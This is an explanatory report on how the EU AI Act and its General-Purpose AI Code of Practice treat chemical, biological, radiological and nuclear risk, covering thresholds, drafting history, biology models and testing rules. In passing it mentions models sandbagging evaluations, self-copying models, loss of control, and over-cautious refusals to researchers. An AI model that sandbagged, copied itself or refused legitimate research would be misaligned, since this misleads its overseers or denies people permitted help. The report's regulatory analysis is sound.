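# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

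## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models, and the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of large AI models can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs this chapter commits, among other things, to find out whether its model could help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to keep that risk at an acceptable level.

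The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, the finished products that people use, and the strictness of the rules depends largely on what a system is for. The Commission's 2021 proposal took that approach. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament, *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, 2025, updated October 2026). This chapter sorts models by what they can do. Rules tied only to a product's intended use would have missed CBRN risk, because no company sells a chatbot for making nerve agents.

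### Which models the strictest rules reach

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many downstream products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are clear examples. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

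The Act places its duties on the provider, which is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* points out that this applies whether or not the company charges for the model. The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers on the Act that a provider outside the EU falls under the same rules once its model is on the EU market.

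Article 53 requires all these providers to produce documentation and adopt a copyright policy. A much smaller group has further obligations because its models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it. Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an unlikely but very severe event, such as an engineered epidemic, can count.

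Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. This is awkward for weapons risk, because a model can teach someone just as much about growing a pathogen after a better model comes out. A fixed numerical threshold elsewhere in the Act partly addresses this problem.

Under Article 51, a model can be classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in two ways. The first way is to have high-impact capabilities, which are presumed if the computation used to train the model exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A floating-point operation is a single step of computer arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The second way is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. The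 Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It weighs criteria such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

Computation is easy to count, but it is a rough proxy for CBRN purposes because it does not measure a model's knowledge of chemistry or biology. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for example because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

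Under Article 52, a provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when the provider knows that it will, which can be before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the Act's reasoning that developers can tell in advance how much computation a model of this size will use, because training one takes so much planning.

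A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, but the arguments must be based on the model's capabilities, according to an account of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can reject these arguments. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

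### Four duties, and where CBRN comes in

Article 55(1) sets out what the provider of a model in this class must do, on top of the duties that every provider has:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a record of it;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
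- keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, document them, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of the four obligations in Article 55 mentions CBRN weapons. A provider that read only that article would have to work out for itself which systemic risks it must deal with.

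Recital 110 links these rules to CBRN risk. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Recital 110 begins with broad categories such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" have drawn attention to so far. These include CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", including for developing a weapon, acquiring a design or using it.

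The phrase about barriers reflects the worry that a model might let more people attempt to develop such weapons, and get further, without the chemists and biologists that state weapons programmes already employ.

Recital 110 lists CBRN risk on equal terms with offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and several other risks, and the list is expressly open-ended. Even so, a provider would struggle to argue that CBRN risk lies outside Article 55, because the definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health and public security, and the recital gives CBRN risk as an example. The Commission read the Act this way before the Code existed. Its 2024 questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, give chemical and biological weapons as an example of systemic risk and cite recital 110. The link is still easy to miss. Xinhua's *EU to expand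 enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) summarises what providers of the most advanced models must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, and does not mention CBRN.

The Act does not set a CBRN test that a model must pass, define what level of risk is too high, or list safeguards against misuse.

### How the Code came about

The legislators left that detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of these codes, which are meant to cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risk, a code should identify the type and nature of the risks and set out measures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. Article 55 leaves open which dangers a provider has to look at, so the code is the first place to specify them.

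Independent experts, rather than Commission officials, drafted the Code, serving as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. According to the Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), there were 13 of these experts, and more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, small companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups. The companies that the Code would govern and their critics therefore contributed to the text, but neither group drafted it.

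The experts produced three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (*EU AI Act unpacked #26*, by the law firm Freshfields, 2025). The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the finished code, but the final version came out on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

According to the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's chapters had separate authors and serve different readers. The Transparency chapter contains a form for providers to document their models. The Copyright chapter covers the policy providers need to comply with EU copyright law. Both correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and contains all of the Code's material on CBRN weapons.

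The Commission says the Safety and Security chapter is for a "small number" of providers, and the chairs assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. This assumption helps explain why the chapter requires so much, since a dozen or so well-funded laboratories can do work that a start-up could not afford. The number of companies is not capped, however, and will grow if training runs of 10^25 operations become cheap and the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged.

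### What following the Code proves

Providers do not have to sign the Code, but the duties in Article 55 bind every provider whose model is in the class. The Code is one way to show that they meet those duties, and Article 55(2) allows them to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A company can also sign a single chapter, as the American developer xAI did with Safety and Security, and show by other means that it meets the duties covered by the rest of the Code.

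The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. This means that the Code's commitments cover what Articles 53 and 55 require. It does not establish that a given company keeps those commitments, or that keeping them is enough in its particular case. According to the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

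In principle, then, the AI Office could find that a signatory had followed the chapter on CBRN risk in full and had still broken Article 55. The Commission seems very unlikely to make that its first case, since it judged the Code adequate itself. A provider would have more protection under a harmonised standard, a technical norm that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Complying with such a standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. This means the law treats the provider as compliant, as far as the standard covers the duty, unless someone shows otherwise. A standard is unlikely to replace the Code soon, since the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

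*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirmed that the Code has limited legal force when it rewrote Article 56(6) of the AI Act. Originally, the AI Office and the Board assessed codes together, and the Commission could then approve a code by implementing act (a binding decision that fills in the details of a law) and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission never used that power on this Code, and the omnibus abolished it. The Commission now assesses codes' adequacy itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. According to Recital 41 of the omnibus, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect".

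The rewrite left a loose end. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one has gone. Recital 41 closes most of the gap by explaining that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for 55(2), because Article 54 is about the representatives whom foreign providers appoint in the EU.)

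### When the rules apply

The duties came first and the means of enforcing them a year later.

| Date | What happens | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin, including the four in Article 55 | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties, with fines if necessary | Article 113, general date of application |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |

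The omnibus changed none of these dates. Its best-known effect was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers products with sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and safety components in regulated goods. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The omnibus regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left Article 111(3) and Article 113(b) unchanged. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect six days later, on 2 August, as scheduled, Euronews reported that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

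During the first year, a provider of a new model in the class already had a legal duty to assess and mitigate CBRN risk, but the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the start of enforcement as 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The extra year for existing models has a limited effect, because developers replace their leading models every few months and each new model has to comply from its first day on the market. It matters most for older models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, since copies stay in use long after the developer has released newer models.

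## What the Code counts as CBRN risk and which models it reaches

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not specify which ones. Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four that companies signing the Safety and Security chapter must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code calls these "specified systemic risks".

### The definition, clause by clause

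Appendix 1.4(1) of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes CBRN risk as the risk of "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". A model could do this by significantly lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing "the potential impact achieved". Either can happen in the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution or use of weapons or materials.

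"Enabling" describes help that a model gives someone else. The model does not have to carry out any part of an attack, and the person may still have to buy equipment, find a workspace and do the lab work. Appendix 1.4(1) does not say how much difference the help must make.

"Accidents" covers cases where no one means harm, such as when a researcher follows a model's bad advice on containing a pathogen. This changes which models look worrying, because wrong instructions tend to make an attack fail but can cause an accident. Appendix 1.3.2 lists a tendency to "hallucinate" (state false things with confidence) among the possible sources of systemic risk.

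The two alternatives in the second sentence, lower barriers and greater impact, are different dangers. Lower barriers, the concern in recital 110 of the Act, lead to more attempts, for instance because a model corrects a beginner's mistakes. Greater impact means that an attack does more harm, for instance because a model helps a trained virologist make a virus more contagious. A provider that tests only whether amateurs do better with its model has therefore tested for only the first danger. The wording on impact does not mention a malicious actor, so it can also cover a careless laboratory.

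The chapter's glossary says that "including" introduces a non-exhaustive set, and "includes" in Appendix 1.4(1) presumably works the same way. So a model that met neither of the two alternatives could still pose CBRN risk under the first sentence.

Significant help with any one of the six stages is enough to meet the definition. Advice on getting hold of a restricted chemical would be enough, for example, even if the model could not help with dispersing it. The word "materials" extends the definition to things that are not yet weapons, such as a pathogen culture or a radioactive source.

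### What "significantly" leaves open

The clause uses "significantly" twice, but the glossary does not define it. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of producing a working agent from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance is ten times higher, but 999 in 1,000 beginners would still fail. One company could call this increase significant and another negligible, and both readings would fit the wording.

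Recital (i) of the chapter helps a little. When in doubt, signatories should read Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. On that approach, the tenfold increase matters far more if the agent is a virus that could kill millions than if it is an irritant gas.

The baseline is a harder problem, because Appendix 1.4(1) does not say what the barriers must be lower than. A signatory could compare people who use its model with people who have only textbooks and a search engine, or with people who use the AI models already on the market. A strong new model might lower barriers a great deal by the first comparison but hardly at all by the second. If every provider compared its model with the latest rival, barriers could fall a long way over a few years without any single release lowering them "significantly". Measure 3.1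 mentions market analyses of other models' capabilities as one kind of information to gather, but it does not make those models the baseline.

The definition also does not specify which malicious actors count, although a lone amateur faces very different barriers from a well-funded group with trained chemists. Appendix 1.3.3 directs signatories to consider the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse a model, but signatories draw up the profiles themselves.

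AI develops quickly, which is a reason to avoid fixed numbers and is also why recital (i) calls for the chapter to be interpreted by its purpose. Without fixed numbers, each company largely supplies its own meaning, at least until the AI Office issues guidance, which signatories are to follow under the same recital when they interpret the chapter.

### Why a signatory cannot rule CBRN risk out

Measure 2.1 has two routes for identifying systemic risks. Most risks go through a three-step process. The signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, starting from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, and finally decides which ones are systemic risks from its model. When making the list, it must draw on examples that include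 privacy, discrimination and harm to the environment, but it can rule out any of them at the last step.

Measure 2.1(2) then adds the specified systemic risks without any filter. A signatory therefore cannot conclude that no CBRN risk arises from its model. It has to write scenarios of how the harm could come about (Measure 2.2), analyse the risk (Commitment 3) and decide whether it is acceptable (Commitment 4), using risk tiers it has set.

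The signatory can still find that the risk is very low, but it has to reach that finding through the analysis, where the AI Office can check its reasoning. Recital (c) says the depth of the assessment should be proportionate to the risk, so a model that is weak in chemistry and biology should need less work than one that can plan a synthesis.

CBRN also appears in Appendix 1.3.1 as a capability that may be a source of systemic risk. Under Appendix 1.3.3, the risk also depends on how the provider releases the model, which tools the model can use and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The same knowledge about toxins is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download and alter than in one that only a few vetted hospitals can use.

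While the experts were still drafting, the list drew complaints that it covered too little and that it covered too much. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, objected that the draft left out harmful bias, discrimination and privacy, although recital 110 of the Act mentions such harms. Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing AI models, argued in its comments on the same draft, *EU AI Act*, that compulsory assessment of the four risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers, and that cyber offence was by far the most concrete of the four. The objection about smaller developers has limited force for now, because few small groups train models anywhere near the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. It would be stronger if the Commission extended the rules to specialised biology models, some of which come from small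 teams.

### How CBRN fits the Act's idea of systemic risk

The drafters in effect applied the filter once for all signatories. Appendix 1.4 says that they based the list on the types, nature and sources of systemic risk and took account of international approaches. Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of a risk using three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition of systemic risk, and six contributing characteristics, several of which fit an epidemic.

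CBRN risks can have an asymmetric impact, where a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. For example, a handful of people could start an outbreak that reaches every member state. The harm can be difficult or impossible to reverse, since nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading between cities, and radioactive contamination can keep people off land for decades. It can also happen quickly. A nerve agent can kill within minutes, and an epidemic can spread for weeks before a vaccine exists, so measures that begin after the release may come too late. An epidemic can also set off further crises in hospitals, trade and public order, which Appendix 1.2 calls "compounding or cascading".

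The remaining two characteristics are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities and that it grows with the model's reach. CBRN risk fits the first well but the second less well, because reach matters only by making it more likely that at least one user is malicious. A little-known model with no safeguards could be more dangerous than a chatbot with good safeguards and a hundred million users.

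A contagious engineered pathogen meets every test in Appendix 1.2. Chemical and radiological attacks usually stay local, so their "significant impact on the Union market" is less obvious. The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which a model cannot supply. Appendix 1.4(1) does not distinguish between the four kinds of weapon, so a signatory has to consider them all, but the principle of proportionality allows it to put most of its effort into biological risk.

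### How the wording changed between drafts

The Code has included CBRN among its systemic risks since the first draft, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to 14 November 2024. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the draft Code puts CBRN second among the types of systemic risk, after offensive cyber capability.

The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission. The CBRN clause in Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) resembles the final one but covers less.

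| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Weapons attacks | Attacks or accidents |
| What the model might do | Lower barriers for malicious actors | Lower barriers for malicious actors, or increase the potential impact |
| Stages | Development, design, acquisition, use | The same four, plus release and distribution |
| Objects | Weapons | Weapons or materials |
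| Legitimate research | A note says that the clause does not affect it | No note in the clause; recital (f) covers the subject |

The additions about accidents and impact matter most. Under the December wording, a company could have focused on whether its model helped unskilled people build weapons. The final text also requires it to consider what skilled people could do with the model's help, and what accidents could happen in legitimate laboratories.

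The old note about research said that the clause was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research and beneficial applications". The weaker statement now in Recital (f) encourages targeted safeguards that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical work. It gives less support to, for example, a vaccine researcher whose questions a cautious model refuses to answer.

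The second draft also gave the criteria for choosing the risks. Besides characteristics such as speed and irreversibility, these included whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess at least part of it. Appendix 1.2 no longer includes these practical criteria, and only a general reference to international approaches remains, in Appendix 1.4. The criteria help explain why the list kept CBRN but dropped discrimination, which had been on it in December. For CBRN, leading AI companies were already testing whether their models could help with weapons.

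The four risks in the final text were in place by March 2025, as Hugging Face's complaint shows. In Commitment II.3 of Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories were still "selecting" the risks significant enough to examine further. The final Commitment 2 uses "identifying" instead, which describes the process better because four of the risks are fixed.

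In a box in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it signs. The list stayed in the Code, so Appendix 1.4(1) does not bind a provider that has not signed. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions lower barriers but not greater impact.

### The Commission's test for a general-purpose model

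Developers train specialised biology models mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and scientists use them to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. Melissa Hopkins (2025), a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that chatbots mainly help more people to attempt an attack, whereas biology models could make an attack or an accident far more devastating. Her example is a future model that predicts how to make a virus like the 1918 influenza more transmissible and deadly.

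The Safety and Security chapter applies only to general-purpose AI models that are classed as having systemic risk. A biology model that isn't general-purpose falls outside the chapter, however dangerous it is.

Paragraph 17 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives an "indicative criterion" for that first test. Training the model must have taken more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data.

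Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, while one that misses it can still qualify if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

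An earlier draft of the guidelines left slightly more room for biology models to count as general-purpose. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for models that generate text or images. It said other models might also count if they were comparably general and capable, without limiting this to exceptional cases. But it treated a model trained only on computer code as too narrow, which suggests that the AI Office already doubted whether skill in a single field was enough. The final guidelines dropped the code example and raised the threshold tenfold. A footnote explains that non-commercial groups had trained the smaller reference models purely for research, so the Commission did not consider them typical of the models the Act should cover.

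### The case for covering ESM3

The debate has centred on ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters partial information about a protein, such as part of its amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function. The model fills in the rest and returns a complete sequence or atomic coordinates. A user can repeat this to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Anyone can download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters run only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

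Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's provider should have to assess and limit the model's risks under Article 55, but conclude that it currently does not have to. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from the intention to the release of the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also cite other researchers who think today's biology tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

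Qureshi and colleagues base their legal argument first on recital 98 of the Act, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and is trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of its training data). ESM3 fits that description. It also performs several distinct tasks within protein science, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, includes biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, and they take this as showing that the legislators had biological risks in mind. However, they read "language" in paragraph 17 as human language. By their description, ESM3 neither takes in nor produces human language, so they conclude that the guidelines exclude it.

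Their figure for training computation probably belongs to a different version of the model. They put the smallest ESM3 at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, well above the threshold, while Hopkins gives 10^24 for the largest. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or small unit, of training data. With the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for the smallest model and 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest, so the published figure fits only the largest. The smallest version, which anyone can download and which worries them most, may therefore meet neither part of the criterion.

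Hopkins thinks the existing guidelines could already cover the largest ESM3 model in two ways. First, the AI Office could clarify that protein and DNA sequences count as language, since paragraph 17 does not require the language to be human. A footnote gives this some support because it treats computer code as text. Second, the AI Office could use the exception in paragraph 20. ESM3 stores knowledge about proteins and reasons across their sequence, structure and function, and Hopkins compares this with the Commission's reasons for regarding language models as general. She adds that biology models work well in combination, because one can produce a viral genome and another can predict how virulent it would be.

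Hopkins prefers guidance for the whole category to decisions on individual models, which could miss any model that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention. She responds to the concern that regulation would hold back useful research by saying that the strictest duties would fall only on the most powerful models and that the Act exempts models made solely for scientific research.

### The case for the narrower reading

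The narrower reading fits the guidelines better. According to paragraph 19, models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". ESM3 lacks the range of a model that can write a contract, explain a chemical reaction and debug a program. One of the guidelines' examples of a model that falls outside the definition, despite training that took 10^24 operations, is a model built for weather patterns or "physical systems", which seems similar to a protein model. If doing many tasks within one field were enough, a weather model that forecast rain, wind and storms could also qualify, and the term "general-purpose" would exclude very little.

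Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences does not show that a model which reads only those sequences is general-purpose. The Commission applies the annex's criteria to models that are already general-purpose, so the reference makes sense for a large language model that can also read DNA.

The Code would also suit such a model badly. Signatories have to cover all four specified systemic risks, so a signatory with a protein model would have to write scenarios in which the model manipulated voters or escaped human control. Proportionality would keep that work short, but the requirement suggests that the drafters were thinking of language models.

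The Code indirectly covers some of the danger from biology models. Appendix 1.3.3 lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of systemic risk, and under recital (b), signatories should consider other software that their models may work with. If a chatbot could run ESM3 for a beginner and explain the results, the chatbot's provider would have to take that into account. The Code would not cover a trained biologist's direct use of ESM3.

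Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. It could also rewrite the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for generality within a field. Legislators could amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose. This would be the most robust solution but also the slowest. The EU could also add biology models to its export controls, though these would not stop misuse inside the EU. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term step and would like new guidelines alongside it. The new guidelines should probably come first, because a provider challenging its designation in court could otherwise cite the Commission's current guidelines in its defence.

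EvolutionaryScale is not on the European Commission's list of signatories. If the Commission designated ESM3, the company would come under Article 55 but not under Appendix 1.4(1), unless it signed the chapter. Without signing, it would have to show in some other way that it had dealt with the biological risk. People who had already downloaded the smallest model would still have their copies.

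## How signatories must measure a model's CBRN capabilities

Every signatory must assess how much its model adds to CBRN risk, because none can remove that risk from its list. Samwald and colleagues set out the steps in Measures 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 of the Code, and the quality rules for testing in Appendix 3. A signatory must complete all the steps at least once before it places a model on the market, though it can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. During development it also runs lighter tests, which do not have to meet Appendix 3, at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation.

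### From a scenario to an estimate of risk

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory uses the definition in Appendix 1.4(1) to write scenarios of how the harm might occur. Their number and level of detail only have to be "appropriate". One scenario might involve two biology graduates who try to grow a known pathogen and ask the model for advice after each failure. Another might involve a well-funded group with its own chemist that wants an agent more harmful than the known ones. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the people in the scenario could, so a signatory that writes scenarios only about unskilled people sets itself an easier test.

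Measure 3.1 adds information that does not depend on the model, which can come from scientific literature, records of past incidents, interviews with experts, forecasts and reviews of training data. For the two graduates, past attempts at biological attacks could show where such groups failed, and virologists could explain which stages usually defeat beginners. The signatory must take these obstacles into account when it designs its tests. For example, if the main obstacle is hands-on skill, a quiz on facts about pathogens will reveal little.

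Measure 3.2 requires signatories to test what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has, and to obtain scores, transcripts and expert ratings. The methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. They must also cover the relevant kinds of input. A beginner can photograph a dish of cells and ask the model whether they look healthy, so a biological test of a model that accepts images should include images. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find abilities that nobody anticipated.

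In Measure 3.3, risk modelling, the signatory combines the scenarios with the evidence to trace the pathways by which harm could occur. The signatory might find that the model saves the chemist's group weeks of reading but does not make up for its lack of a suitable laboratory. This analysis identifies where the model changes the outcome and where another obstacle still stops the group.

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can give a probability distribution, a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is understandable, because there have been too few CBRN attacks to calculate reliable frequencies. But if one company reports "moderate" and another reports a 1% chance of a very large loss, the AI Office cannot easily tell which model is more dangerous. Each signatory then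 uses its estimate, along with its risk tiers and safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### What makes a test good enough

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as run. The glossary's examples of this include a large enough sample, repeated runs and keeping the test questions out of the model's training data. External validity means that the result indicates reasonably well what happens outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

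AISI, the UK government's AI testing institute, reports that an international network of such institutes agrees on a similar principle, that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. Full openness is difficult in this field because publishing hard virology questions with their answers could help an attacker, and the material could also end up in the next model's training data. The Code's glossary allows signatories to show reproducibility by securely releasing the material to the AI Office instead of publishing it.

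A model's score also depends on how hard testers try to draw out its abilities. Appendix 3.2 calls this elicitation and requires signatories to minimise the risk that testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can give the model more computing time, better prompts, software tools or extra training. Their elicitation must at least match what the misusers in the scenario could manage, and it must also match how customers are likely to use the model. If the company plans to sell the model with a web browser and a program for analysing DNA, testing it without them would break this rule.

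Refusals can also distort the result, because a model trained to refuse questions about toxins will score badly on them even if it is capable of answering. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams therefore get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, often called the "helpful-only" version, if one exists. Appendix 3.3 separately covers tests of the safeguards themselves.

The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Appendix 3.4 gives three indicative qualifications: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised test, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The team also needs adequate computing power, staff and time. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. That period is enough for question sets and expert interviews, but a trial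 in which beginners learn laboratory work takes much longer.

### When outsiders must test the model

A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent external evaluators to test the model as well, with two exceptions.

The first exception applies when a signatory cannot find a suitable evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter for CBRN, because probably few people know both weapons agents and language models well.

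The second exception covers a "similarly safe or safer model", which Appendix 2 defines by comparison with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment, been found to have acceptable risks and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The signatory must know enough about how the reference model works, and the Code treats this condition as met for the signatory's own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

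The new model then has to pass three tests under Appendix 2.2:

- the signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the risk in question;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- no known difference between the two models, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, could be expected to increase the risk materially.

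The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a signatory could skip outside testing of a model for CBRN risk and still need it for cyber offence. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The July 2025 cut-off is generous because it allows reference models that never went through the Code's process. Claude Opus 4, from the American developer Anthropic, was available by then. According to a summary of Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for the model, the company could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. A signatory that wanted to use such a model as its reference would have to explain why this finding was not a reasonable ground for concern.

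Another weakness of the Code is that it does not specify how many modest gains a series of models can make before the total is no longer "minor". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. The new model differed only modestly on chemical and biological tests and kept several of the earlier model's weaknesses. A strict signatory would compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested rather than with its immediate predecessor.

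### Who counts as independent and qualified

The glossary requires an independent evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and to reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Appendix 3.5 also requires expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and proper information security. Neither passage explains how to treat an evaluator that earns most of its income from fees from AI companies.

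The AI Office held an online workshop on this question on 15 July 2026. It selected 20 organisations with a record in evaluation or AI governance, and experts from 19 of them attended. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limited the subject to evaluators that providers engage, excluding the scientific panel and the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

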